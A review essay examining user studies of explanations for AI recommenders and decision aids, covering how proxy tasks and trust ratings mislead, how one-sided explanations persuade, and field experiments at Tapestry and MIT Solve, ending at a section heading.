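It is much easier to ask people whether they trust a system, or to test whether an explanation lets them predict its output, than to study the decision that matters. The second method is a proxy task, meaning a task that stands in for that decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both methods with photographs of food in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*.

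In the first experiment, 183 people saw 24 plates and learned whether each one exceeded a certain fat content. They then guessed what a simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, would answer. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves: 65 received recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 received recommendations alone and 18 had no help.

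| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the AI's answer: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Guessing the AI's answer: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Guessing the AI's answer: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
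| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, people who guessed the AI's answers preferred the similar plates, but people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient list. The guessing scores were the same for both kinds of explanation, so they could not be used to predict that the two would differ when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that guessing forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it.

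Trust was also misleading, because people trusted the ingredient list more but were much worse at overriding mistakes when they had it. This evidence is limited, since overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* also reports that trust and accuracy were both higher when recommendations came with explanations than when they came alone. Trust was 3.56 rather than 3.17, and accuracy was 74% rather than 68%, while people without any help scored 46%. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because only 19 people received recommendations alone and the significance test apparently counted each person's 24 answers as separate observations. There was also no group with random explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

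Watching people more closely does not necessarily solve the problem. When 11 participants had to think aloud while deciding, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the guessing task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention than they otherwise would have.

Later studies suggest that trust ratings mostly reflect how often people agree with the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the system more also agreed with it more often (a correlation of 0.43). *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) measured how connected people felt to an AI, using questions that included some about trust. Those who felt more connected made more accurate decisions (0.26) but also overrelied more (0.22), as one would expect if they simply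 followed a mostly accurate system more often.

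## Do explanations help people choose for themselves?

In one of the earliest experiments on explanations, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl showed that explaining a recommendation can make people more likely to accept it (*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, 2000). That may be enough for a shop, but customers benefit only if the items they accept suit them better than those they would have chosen without the explanations.

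Bilgic and Mooney argued in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005) that an explanation should help people make an informed judgement rather than sell them the item. Gedikli, Jannach and Ge later compared types of explanation in *How Should I Explain?* (2014). Both studies used the before-and-after rating test, but participants read more about the item instead of trying it. According to Balog, Radlinski and Petrov's summary in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023), certain types of explanation led people to over- or underestimate an item's real value.

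Tintarev and Masthoff list seven possible aims for explanations: transparency, trust, satisfaction, persuasiveness, effectiveness (better decisions), efficiency (faster decisions) and scrutability (letting users correct the system). Balog and Radlinski's 2020 paper on measuring these aims is subtitled *The Conflicting Goals of Explanations*. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) builds on that paper's measures, and two of its survey statements illustrate the conflict. The statement for persuasiveness is "The text makes me want to watch this movie", and the one for effectiveness is "The text helps me to determine how well I will like this movie".

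Suppose film X would bore Ana. If she learns from the explanation that X is slow, she should agree with the second statement and disagree with the first. But she has to answer before watching X, so even her answer about effectiveness is only an opinion. An explanation that wrongly convinces her that she will love X could score well on both.

### Praise, criticism and choice

Balog, Radlinski and Petrov, all at Google, measured what people chose instead of asking for their opinions. Their 129 participants, paid contractors in the United States, first marked which of 400 films they had seen and how much they liked those films. Three recommenders then jointly ranked the films each person had not seen. In each of 12 tasks, participants imagined being offered one free film on a journey and chose from three films, one each from the top, middle and bottom thirds of their ranking.

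Two tasks had no explanations. In two others, every film had a balanced explanation with two good points and two bad points taken from customer reviews. In the remaining eight, one film picked at random had an explanation in which at least three of the four points were good, or at least three were bad, while the other two films had balanced explanations. The table shows how often participants chose each film. In the last two columns, the praise or criticism applies to the film in that row.

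| Predicted preference | No explanations | All balanced | Mostly praise | Mostly criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 43% | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Middle | 31% | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Lowest | 26% | 32% | 38% | 21% |

Balog and colleagues emphasise that criticism cut choices of the best film by 9%, and that praise raised choices of the worst film by almost 19%. These are relative changes from the balanced condition, equal to about 3 and 6 percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlap. Comparing praise with criticism gives better evidence of persuasion. The difference is 12 points for the best and middle films and 17 points for the worst film, where the intervals do not overlap.

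The format of the explanations also seems to have affected choices. Half were lists with a thumb up or down beside each point, and half were prose that a language model had written from the same kind of list. With lists, participants chose the middle film 45% of the time when its explanation was mostly praise and 19% when it was mostly criticism. With prose, they chose it 39% and 40% of the time. Balog and colleagues suggest that fluent text can obscure differences that are obvious from the thumbs. However, each percentage comes from only about 86 choices, and prose did shift choices in the expected direction for the other two films.

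The experiment cannot show whether the changed choices were worse, because its standard was the recommenders' own ranking and nobody watched a film afterwards. Without explanations, participants chose the top-ranked film 43% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, so the ranking was only a rough guide to what people wanted. If Ana rejects the top film because reviewers found it predictable, her choice may be better than the recommenders predicted.

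The experiment shows that a service can influence choices without lying. Every film in the study had at least four good and four bad points, and the researchers changed only which ones people saw. A shop that always shows the good points will sell more of whatever it recommends, including items its customers will regret buying.

### Recognising a bad recommendation

Helping people choose for themselves includes helping them notice when the system is wrong. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) tested whether local or global explanations do this better. The study used Semantic Sanity, a service that builds a feed of computer science papers around a topic.

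Semantic Sanity uses a linear model that gives each of 15,000 terms a weight. The global explanation lists the 80 terms with the highest weights. The local explanation lists two to four terms for one paper. The service chooses these by multiplying each term's weight by its TF-IDF value, which is high when a term is common in that paper but rare in others. For example, a term with a weight of 0.5 and a TF-IDF value of 0.4 adds 0.20 to a paper's score, more than the 0.09 added by a term with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, even though the latter ranks higher globally. The service also adds some randomness to the choice of local terms so that papers do not all show the same ones.

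In the first experiment, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes making a feed on a topic of their own as relevant as possible. Half of them used local and global explanations in turn, and the other half had both together. Afterwards they rated statements about how the explanations had helped. People who had both together were more confident that they could explain how the feed should improve than people who had only global explanations (p = 0.015) or only local ones (p = 0.030). They were also more inclined to want local explanations limited to the most important terms (p = 0.038).

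None of these three differences was significant after correction for the number of tests. With more than twenty comparisons, about one should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The strongest difference was also in confidence, and nobody checked whether the participants' ideas would have improved the feed.

The second experiment, with 30 computer science researchers, had correct answers. Three annotators had agreed on which papers fitted two prepared topics, misinformation on social media and educational technology for diverse users. Participants had three tasks:

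1. They judged whether each of six recommended papers was relevant, although three of them were not. Each answer added their confidence, from 1 to 7, to their score if it was right and subtracted it if it was wrong, so scores ran from −42 to 42.
2. They predicted how the system would rank three relevant papers, one of which it had wrongly placed near the bottom of the feed.
3. They rated how well they could explain what the system should change.

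Again, no difference between local, global and combined explanations was significant. Radensky and colleagues then ran an unplanned analysis of speed. On the misinformation feed, people with both kinds of explanation took longer over the first task than people with only global explanations (p = 0.020) or only local ones (p = 0.045), and longer over the second task than people with only global explanations (p = 0.018). These results come from 22 people in three groups and were not corrected for multiple comparisons. The other feed did not show the same pattern, and in a follow-up study with time limits, no type of explanation was clearly better for spotting mistakes.

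The two feeds had different faults, which may explain part of this. In the misinformation feed, the model gave too much weight to "covid", so it ranked papers about other misinformation too low. Anyone who reads the global list can see that term. In the education feed, the model had learned about ethnic diversity but not gender diversity, and a missing term is much harder to notice than one with too much weight.

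Any advantage of global explanations in this study may disappear with a deep network, because the study's recommender is linear. One list of weights describes a linear model correctly for every paper, and multiplying those weights by a paper's inputs gives its local explanation. A deep recommender has no such list, because the effect of one input depends on the others, as with films A and B in Ana's history. A global explanation of a deep network would have to simplify, and might be wrong about the recommendation a user wants to check.

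The way participants judged the papers is more likely to apply to other models, because they could tell from a title and abstract whether a paper was relevant. Radensky and colleagues suspect that explanations add little here and may help more when people can learn less from the item itself, as with a recommended author or artist.

People may also ignore local explanations. In the first experiment, nine of the 30 participants said they forgot or rarely used them, while only one said that about the global explanation. In the second experiment, participants opened local explanations 9.3 times on average without a global explanation and 2.7 times with one, though the interface with the global explanation also made it harder to open several local ones at once.

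Neither experiment had a group without explanations. Radensky and colleagues left out such a group from the first because earlier studies had established that explanations make recommenders more transparent. But those studies do not establish that explanations help people spot irrelevant papers, so even a clear difference between local and global explanations would not have shown that either was better than no explanation.

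### What people say about explanations

In most recent studies, researchers ask participants for their opinions. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha randomly assigned 759 people in the United States to three groups, all of which received film recommendations from the language model GPT-4 Turbo. The first group got no explanation, the second got a generic text about the film, and the third got a text that related the film to others the person had watched. Participants rated up to ten recommendations on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

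| Rating | No explanation | Generic text | Text with viewing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust and scrutability | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Effectiveness, efficiency and helpfulness | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Intention to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

The text with the viewing history did best in every row, and the generic text lowered the intention to watch compared with no explanation. However, these comparisons treat the 2,740 ratings as if each came from a different person. Feng and colleagues also fitted a regression that allows for several ratings by the same person. In that analysis, the text with the viewing history still raised the measure in the first row and the intention to watch, but its effects on the two middle rows were no longer significant, and nor was the drop in intention to watch from the generic text.

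The texts also differed in tone. One published generic explanation describes *Interstellar* as being "like a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness". The version that used the viewing history compares it with *Inception*, *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*. Some people may have preferred the second text because it had fewer jokes. A smaller experiment with 140 people and another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave broadly similar results, though some were not statistically significant.

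Intention to watch is a doubtful measure of informed choice because every well-founded rejection counts as a failure. One man told the interviewers that the recommended films did not interest him, and that he felt he understood they "weren't for me". If he was right, the explanation had done what Bilgic and Mooney wanted, but his answer would have lowered the explanation's score.

Trust poses a similar problem. In *Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026), 54 people used CourseMapper, which recommends videos and articles about concepts that a learner has marked as not understood. Everyone tried two versions of the same explanation. One showed the similarity between an item and the learner's concepts with coloured bands, word clouds and bar charts, and the other gave the same percentages in sentences.

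| Rating | Text | Visual | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.98 | 0.378 |
| Transparency (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.94 | 0.426 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 5.64 | 0.007 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.21 | 0.014 |

Ain and colleagues conclude that the visual version produced more "appropriate trust", which they define much like appropriate reliance, but they did not test this. Their trust scale measured people's willingness to depend on the system, and they did not record whether anyone rejected an unhelpful video or chose one that taught them something. Both versions gave the same information about the same kind of recommendations, so the higher trust may simply reflect a more pleasant design. One participant raised this problem, saying that trust depends on the accuracy of the results, not on how quickly one can take them in.

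People do not necessarily decide better with the format they prefer. In this study, 46 of the 54 participants preferred the visual version. Ain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Szymanski and colleagues (2021) in which people also preferred visual explanations, but those without expertise performed better with text.

Perceived transparency is also a poor guide to whether people understand a deep recommender. In *What Are We Optimizing For?*, Sun, Wu and colleagues had 445 active users of the film site MovieLens rate lists of 12 films on scales from 1 to 5. Each user saw three lists from deep recommenders and one from a classic method. The lists gave titles, years and links but no explanations. The table shows the average ratings for what Sun and colleagues call transparency (how well users understood why they got these films), trustworthiness (how convinced they were that they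 would enjoy them) and accuracy (how well the films matched their interests).

| Recommender | Type | Transparency | Trustworthiness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD (matrix factorisation) | Classic | 3.59 | 3.50 | 3.28 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | Deep | 3.52 | 3.47 | 3.21 |
| Similar users | Classic | 3.25 | 3.23 | 3.01 |
| GLocal-K | Deep | 3.20 | 3.14 | 2.88 |
| BERT4Rec | Deep | 2.93 | 3.10 | 2.81 |
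| SSE-PT | Deep | 2.40 | 2.88 | 2.82 |

Three of the four deep recommenders scored significantly below SVD on transparency and trustworthiness, but the fourth, neural collaborative filtering, did not. The similar-users method also scored below SVD, although it is probably the easiest of the six to explain. The ratings therefore do not match how easy the methods are to explain.

The ratings do follow how well the films matched people's interests. The order of the recommenders is almost the same in all three columns. People who like the films they are shown apparently feel they understand why they got them. SSE-PT, whose lists people found the most unexpected, had the lowest transparency score. A good recommender could therefore raise the transparency score of a useless explanation.

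The study is also weak evidence that deep recommenders in general are less trusted. Sun and colleagues trained the four networks on recent MovieLens ratings but kept the settings that worked best on an older dataset, so better tuning might have produced better lists. Only 14% of the people who received the survey replied. Respondents' comments suggest that people want different things from a recommender. One wanted to know why an unusual film was on the list, while another trusted MovieLens because they could not tell where its recommendations came from.

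### Who took part, and what the explanations described

*Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 158 user studies of recommendation explanations, from 124 papers published from 2017 to 2022. Researchers mostly recruited participants at universities or on paid crowdsourcing websites. Participants' average age was usually between 20 and 40. In every study that reported a breakdown of education levels, most participants had a bachelor's degree or were studying for one, and 22 studies recruited only students. Of the 7,646 participants whose country is known, 3,381 lived in the United States, more than three times as many as in Japan, which came second. Very few came from Africa, Latin America, Eastern Europe or South-East Asia.

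The participants also tended to know the field well, often as regular viewers, listeners or shoppers. A frequent viewer may recognise a misleading explanation because she already knows the director or has read about the film. Someone who watches two films a year has less knowledge to check the explanation against, so results from frequent viewers may underestimate how strongly a one-sided explanation would influence occasional viewers.

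Only 31 of the 124 papers in the survey tested whether the effects of explanations depended on who the users were. Slightly fewer than half of their 165 findings showed a difference. For example, trust in explanations differed between participants in France, Japan and the United States. Domain experience had no significant effect in most of the few comparisons that tested it. Just 15 findings concerned effectiveness, compared with 27 on persuasiveness and 39 on how good people thought the explanation was.

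Newer studies have broader samples in some respects. Participants in the experiment by Feng and colleagues had an average age of 53, and Ain and colleagues recruited people in Germany, Pakistan and Iran, though still through universities and academic networks. Neither study measured how well people chose. The table compares the five experiments by what they measured and what their explanations described.

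| Experiment | Outcome | Standard for a good choice | Content of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balog and colleagues | Choice of one film from three | Predicted preference | Points from reviews |
| Radensky and colleagues, second experiment | Judgements of which papers were relevant | Agreement of three annotators | Terms from a linear model |
| Feng and colleagues | Opinions and intention to watch | None | Text by a language model |
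| Ain and colleagues | Control, transparency, trust and satisfaction | None | Similarity between items and the learner's concepts |
| Sun and colleagues | Opinions of lists | None | No explanation |

Only the first two studies compared people's answers with a standard, and the first used a prediction as its standard. Neither used a deep recommender. Balog and colleagues combined a nearest-neighbour method, matrix factorisation and a linear model, and did not intend their explanations to describe why any of these had picked a film. Feng and colleagues used a deep network as the recommender, but did not test whether its texts described how it had chosen the films.

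The older studies do not fill this gap. In the survey by Wardatzky and colleagues, 103 of the 165 findings came from studies where researchers simulated the explanations or did not report how they were generated. Another 21 came from explanations built into the recommender. Of the 165 findings, 107 concerned recommenders that match the content of items to a user's interests, and only 10 concerned pure collaborative filtering, which learns from the behaviour of many users. The user studies of counterfactuals from PRINCE and from Černý and colleagues used explanations computed from recommenders that were not neural networks, and they collected participants' opinions of the explanations, not their choices of items.

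## Do explanations improve decisions made at work with a recommender?

The closest test is *Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, October 2024), a job-matching study with ten job candidates, ten recruiters and ten company representatives. Each participant picked the best of five options scored by a graph neural network, the predecessor of OKRA. Candidates chose a vacancy for an imaginary job seeker, while recruiters and company representatives chose an applicant for a vacancy. Each person chose twice from the same five options, once with the network's real explanations and once with random ones, in random order.

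The researchers trained the network on records from Zhaopin, China's largest online recruitment platform. It scored each pairing of a candidate and a vacancy from the chains of facts that connect them, such as a skill the candidate shares with someone who once held a similar job. The explanation showed the three chains with the highest attention weights as a graph, a bar chart and a short text that ChatGPT wrote from the same numbers. For the random version, the researchers replaced the attention weights with random ones that also added up to 1.

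The right answer, which also came from Zhaopin, was the option that had progressed furthest in reality, on a scale from no contact to an actual match. Each pick scored between 0 and 3 points.

| Group | Score, random | Score, real | p | Seconds, random | Seconds, real | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.000 | 262 | 230 | 0.481 |
| Company representatives | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.579 | 539 | 480 | 0.853 |
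| Recruiters | 1.80 | 1.40 | 0.481 | 299 | 282 | 0.684 |
| All 30 | 1.33 | 1.03 | – | 366 | 330 | – |

Real explanations did not significantly improve speed or correctness in any group, and all three groups scored slightly lower with them. If the best option earned 3 points, at most ten of the 30 picks made with real explanations were the best option. Participants still rated the real explanations slightly higher on a 10-point scale for transparency (7.43 against 7.12), usefulness (7.02 against 6.65) and trust (6.65 against 6.36), but these differences were not significant either.

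### What the participants did with the explanations

Participants talked aloud as they worked, and most used the text as a summary of the CV or vacancy. They took facts from it, such as a candidate's years in accounting, and weighed those facts themselves. Recruiters and company representatives most often picked a candidate whose experience resembled the vacancy, and they described that experience as the main reason for the network's recommendation. This was correct for the real explanation, but they said the same about the random one, in which experience had a below-average weight.

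The real weights could also mislead people. They were often concentrated on one chain of facts, which sometimes had a weight above 0.9, while the random weights were nearly equal. One participant chose the wrong candidate because the lines in that candidate's graph were thicker. Schellingerhout and colleagues suggest that nearly equal weights left people free to use their own knowledge, whereas the real weights sometimes contradicted them. They call this resistance "healthy friction" and recommend designing for it. In their data, however, people chose slightly worse when the explanations had more friction, so the benefit is still a hypothesis.

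The explanations did not show which facts counted against a match. Some participants also wrongly assumed that the five options were the network's top five and read every listed fact as a point in favour.

Many participants called the explanations a push in the right direction but too generic to base a decision on. They wanted explanations tied directly to the documents, for example that the vacancy requires two years of experience and the candidate has them. They also distrusted arguments about other people, such as someone with similar skills who had once filled the same vacancy. But a graph network scores a match partly through such people, so an explanation that left them out would be more convincing but less faithful to the model.

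### How small an effect could 30 people have revealed?

Schellingerhout and colleagues tested each group of ten separately and treated the two rounds as if different people had completed them. By the usual calculation, a comparison of ten with ten has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. Here that is a little more than one point on a scale of three, and few changes to an interface have so large an effect.

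Comparing each person's two scores across all 30 participants would have been more sensitive, but would still have needed a difference of about half a point. Only seven people changed their choice between rounds, so a test that counts how many improved and how many got worse would be significant only if all seven had moved in the same direction.

A large gain from real explanations is unlikely under these conditions, but a small gain or a considerable loss remains possible. Treating the rounds as independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty, gives a 95% interval for the effect from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of about 0.1.

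The conditions were unfavourable, though. Both versions listed the same facts, and in the text they often differed only in wording such as "somewhat important" or "very important". Participants had usually decided in the first round. No group worked without explanations, so the study tested only whether real attention weights were better than random ones, not whether the list of facts helped. Nobody had checked how well the real weights matched the network's computation. The native Dutch speakers in the study were also judging matches from the Chinese job market, using CVs that ChatGPT had written from lists of skills and past jobs.

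### Where people look

Think-aloud remarks show only what people can put into words. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, also recorded where people looked. Their 16 participants worked at a hospital, 12 of them as ward managers or assistant managers who draw up rotas. Each participant accepted or declined 12 suggestions for improving a rota, six without explanations and six with them, in balanced order.

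The suggestions came from a fixed procedure that assigned penalty points to a rota for overstaffing, understaffing and broken working-time rules, then looked for single shift changes that would reduce the penalty. Each explanation named the part of the penalty that the change reduced most, for example "reduction of overstaffing". The explanations were therefore guaranteed by design to match the procedure, although they left out the smaller effects of each change.

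| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the rota (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

Acceptance and confidence hardly changed, but the shifts in attention were significant after correction for multiple tests. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the rota by eye. It is just as possible that people checked the rota too little, since a bad suggestion would be visible there. The study cannot show which is right because it recorded whether people accepted the suggestions, not whether the suggestions were good. With 16 people, it would probably also have missed a change in acceptance of less than about one suggestion in six.

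Another part of the study used a neural network's forecasts of staff absences and patients' care needs. The researchers drew shaded bands by hand to show how uncertain each forecast was. Participants were less confident in their decisions with the bands (3.94 out of 7) than without them (5.00). Lower confidence would be appropriate if people understood the uncertainty, but they often didn't. When they had to name the days with the least uncertain forecast of care needs, they scored only 0.38 on a measure where 1 means naming exactly the right days.

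### When the advice is wrong

Two laboratory experiments used tasks with right answers and gave enough wrong advice to observe participants overriding it. The first, *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), compared a local explanation with extra information about the task. Its 180 participants each played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should land. For each of ten landings, they studied six charts, such as heating and acceleration over time, and made a first decision. They then saw a "Mission Computer" recommendation and made a final decision.

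The researchers had written the computer's answers in advance, so it was not a recommender. It was right in six of the ten landings and failed in particular kinds of weather. The local explanation was one sentence naming the two or three charts behind the computer's answer. The task information was three screens, shown before the charts, on the probe's position, its angle of entry and the weather. Participants got the explanation, the task information, both or neither.

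Participants without help made the right final decision about 70% of the time. With any form of help, the average was significantly higher, at about 80%, and the three forms did not differ significantly from each other. Agreement with the computer tended to rise when it was right and fall when it was wrong, as one would want, but people still accepted roughly 40% of its wrong verdicts.

This is the clearest gain from a local explanation in these work-related experiments, but the design makes the result hard to apply to a deep recommender. The computer's sentence cited charts on the screen. When the computer was wrong, those charts were ambiguous or contradicted its verdict, so a careful reader could catch the mistake by looking at them. A recruiter who learns that a network gave a candidate's last job a weight of 0.9 has nothing comparable to check. The data for participants with no help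 and for those with only the task information also came from two earlier experiments, so the four groups were not part of a single random assignment.

Srivastava and Feigh argue that task information is the better choice because people with only the sentence were slightly more likely to change their decision to match the computer's. The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001 for this measure, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.02. The test also covers all four groups at once, so it does not establish a difference between the sentence and the screens. People who saw the screens also had the advantage of learning the computer's assessment of the landing conditions. That assessment was always correct, and the weather predicted the computer's later mistakes.

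The second experiment concerned hiring and lending. In *The Explanation Scope Does Not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed their own data from 96 people who screened job applicants and 146 who decided on loan applications. Models based on decision trees recommended a yes or no for each application, and were right 79% and 83% of the time in tests. Each recommendation came with the model's confidence. Some participants also saw a local explanation, which showed how much each of the applicant's features contributed to the recommendation. The others saw a summary of rules, which Cau and Spano call a model-centric explanation.

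When the advice was right, the regression results imply these shares of correct decisions:

| Model's stated confidence | Rule summary | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

The advantage of local explanations was significant (p = 0.030), but the model's stated confidence had a much larger effect. When people were given a rule summary and the model's confidence was low, they did no better than chance on these yes-or-no questions. Cau and Spano report a gain of about 6% from local explanations, which is somewhat less than their coefficients imply.

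The comparison does not clearly separate local from model-centred explanations. The model-centred rules in the loan task came from Anchors, which finds a rule sufficient for one particular prediction and so normally counts as a local method. The analysis also includes no participants who saw the advice without an explanation, so it cannot show that either kind was better than no explanation.

Cau and Spano analysed wrong advice only where the model's stated confidence was low, which left 133 decisions. Wrong advice given with high confidence is probably harder to resist. They divided participants by "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. Among people with low scores, 28% copied the wrong advice with a rule summary and 11% with a local explanation. Among people with high scores, 17% copied it with a rule summary and 24% with a local explanation.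 The pattern is interesting but fragile, because its p-value is 0.041, each rate rests on about 33 decisions, and the coefficients printed for the hiring task imply much higher rates, between 62% and 81%.

### Decisions with real consequences

At the fashion company Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, employees decide how many items of each product to send to each shop. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on these decisions. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the recommended quantity for half of the decisions was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, while the rest came from a machine learning model that used patterns in 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

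Employees accepted more recommendations from a model they could not interpret than from a simple average, which they could. Where the two models performed about equally well, using the average led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue because employees overrode it more often. In interviews, employees told stories about why the average had gone wrong in particular cases. DeStefano and colleagues conclude that employees overestimated how well they understood it.

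This result is limited evidence against explanations because the experiment compared a transparent rule with an opaque model, and neither came with a local explanation. Employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, which DeStefano and colleagues think made them more willing to accept it. The transparent rule, a plain average of three weeks, may have looked too crude to trust. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to give everyone the same opaque model and add explanations for only some of them.

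Revenue is also a limited measure of judgement, because it can rise simply when staff agree more often with a good model. The experiment shows that many overrides were bad, but not that employees using the opaque model knew which recommendations to reject.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022) describes a field experiment that added explanations to a single system. Counsellors at a public employment agency saw an algorithm's estimate of a job seeker's risk of long-term unemployment and could keep it or replace it with their own. One group also saw SHAP values. The hypothesis was that counsellors would feel more confident when the explanation named causes they already believed in. This would be a warning sign if their confidence rose equally for right and wrong estimates.

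### A study whose conclusions changed

The largest of these field experiments on written reasons took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects. The first version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), describes how 72 experts and 156 volunteers decided which of 48 real proposals on health equity should go on to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Each person worked under two of the three conditions, chosen at random.

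GPT-4 did not rank the proposals. The researchers also stressed that the reasons it gave were plausible text, not an account of how it had reached its recommendation. The experiment therefore tests how reasons persuade people rather than how faithful explanations inform them.

People who saw a recommendation from GPT-4 were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than people who worked alone. Adding reasons made no significant difference for objective criteria, such as whether an application was complete, but for subjective criteria people followed the advice 12 points more often when it came with reasons. Experts and volunteers reacted alike. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, people who clicked on the advice more often were also more likely to override it, especially if they saw reasons. Looking more closely may have led them to override the advice,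 or they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

This first version measured whether people followed the advice, but not whether they were right to follow it. Lane and colleagues said creative proposals have no single correct answer, and concluded that AI could standardise objective assessments while people remained indispensable for subjective ones.

Later in 2025, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported the same experiment under a new title, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They warned that the written reasons might lead people to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. In the abstract, they report 3,002 screening decisions and ask whether written reasons strengthen or weaken human oversight.

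The trade outlet iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that, in the latest version, recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not, although people followed them more often. People given reasons were also less likely to challenge wrong advice. The standard for a right decision was now the judgement of four human experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the vendor Okoone.

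In all three versions, giving reasons made people more likely to follow the advice. The researchers' verdict on this compliance changed once they had a standard to judge it against. That standard is open to doubt. If the four experts and GPT-4 share a preference for conventional proposals, following GPT-4 would look like good judgement even when it eliminated the most original ideas. Still, such a bias would not easily explain why the same advice worked better without reasons than with them.

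Giving people more insight into recommendations did not improve their decisions at Tapestry or MIT Solve. At Tapestry, people relied less on a model they could understand, because employees can find points to dispute in a transparent rule. At MIT Solve, people relied more on advice that came with reasons, because they could use the written justification as their own argument.

### Positive results, and what they measured

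Some reports from workplaces are more favourable. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher who studies loan decisions says that decisions improve when lenders carefully design how staff and algorithms work together. This includes showing the model's reasoning when appropriate, highlighting signs that the model may not fit a case, and setting rules for when staff may override it. Since explanations are only one part of this design, a lender who added them without setting rules for overrides could not count on the same improvement.

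Rollwagen and colleagues cite another case, by Shia and colleagues, in which a hospital system produced complete rotas for 156 nurses and explained its workload predictions with SHAP values. Scheduling took much less time and produced fewer errors, but software that writes the whole rota could bring both improvements without any explanation. The benefit linked to the explanations was greater satisfaction among nurses who engaged with them, but satisfied nurses may also be more inclined to read explanations.

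### Which of these systems were deep recommenders?

Only the job-matching study used a neural network to score several items for a choice among them.

| Study | System | Deep recommender? | Standard for a right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schellingerhout and colleagues | Graph neural network scoring job matches | Yes | Recorded outcomes on Zhaopin |
| Srivastava and Feigh | Scripted verdicts on landings | No | Known answers |
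| Cau and Spano | Decision-tree models, yes or no for each application | No | Known answers from datasets |
| DeStefano and colleagues | Moving average or machine learning model recommending quantities | No, advice on a quantity | Stock, sales and revenue |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | Rule-based suggestions using neural forecasts | No | None for the suggestions |
| Lane and colleagues | Language model recommending pass or fail | No, although GPT-4 is a deep network | Four experts, in the latest version |

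A person can check a yes-or-no recommendation by looking at one case, but checking a ranking also requires looking at the alternatives. A recruiter may agree that a candidate is suitable and still miss a better one further down the list. Among the studies, only the work on job matching could detect that mistake.

### What EU law requires of recruitment systems

As Schellingerhout and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act treats AI in recruitment as high-risk. Providers must make such systems transparent enough for employers to interpret the output. The people who oversee the systems must be able to disregard or override that output, and they should stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. An applicant significantly affected by a decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the employer's answer does not have to explain the system's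 score. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that lawmakers had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

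## Why can explanations raise agreement without raising accuracy, and what helps?

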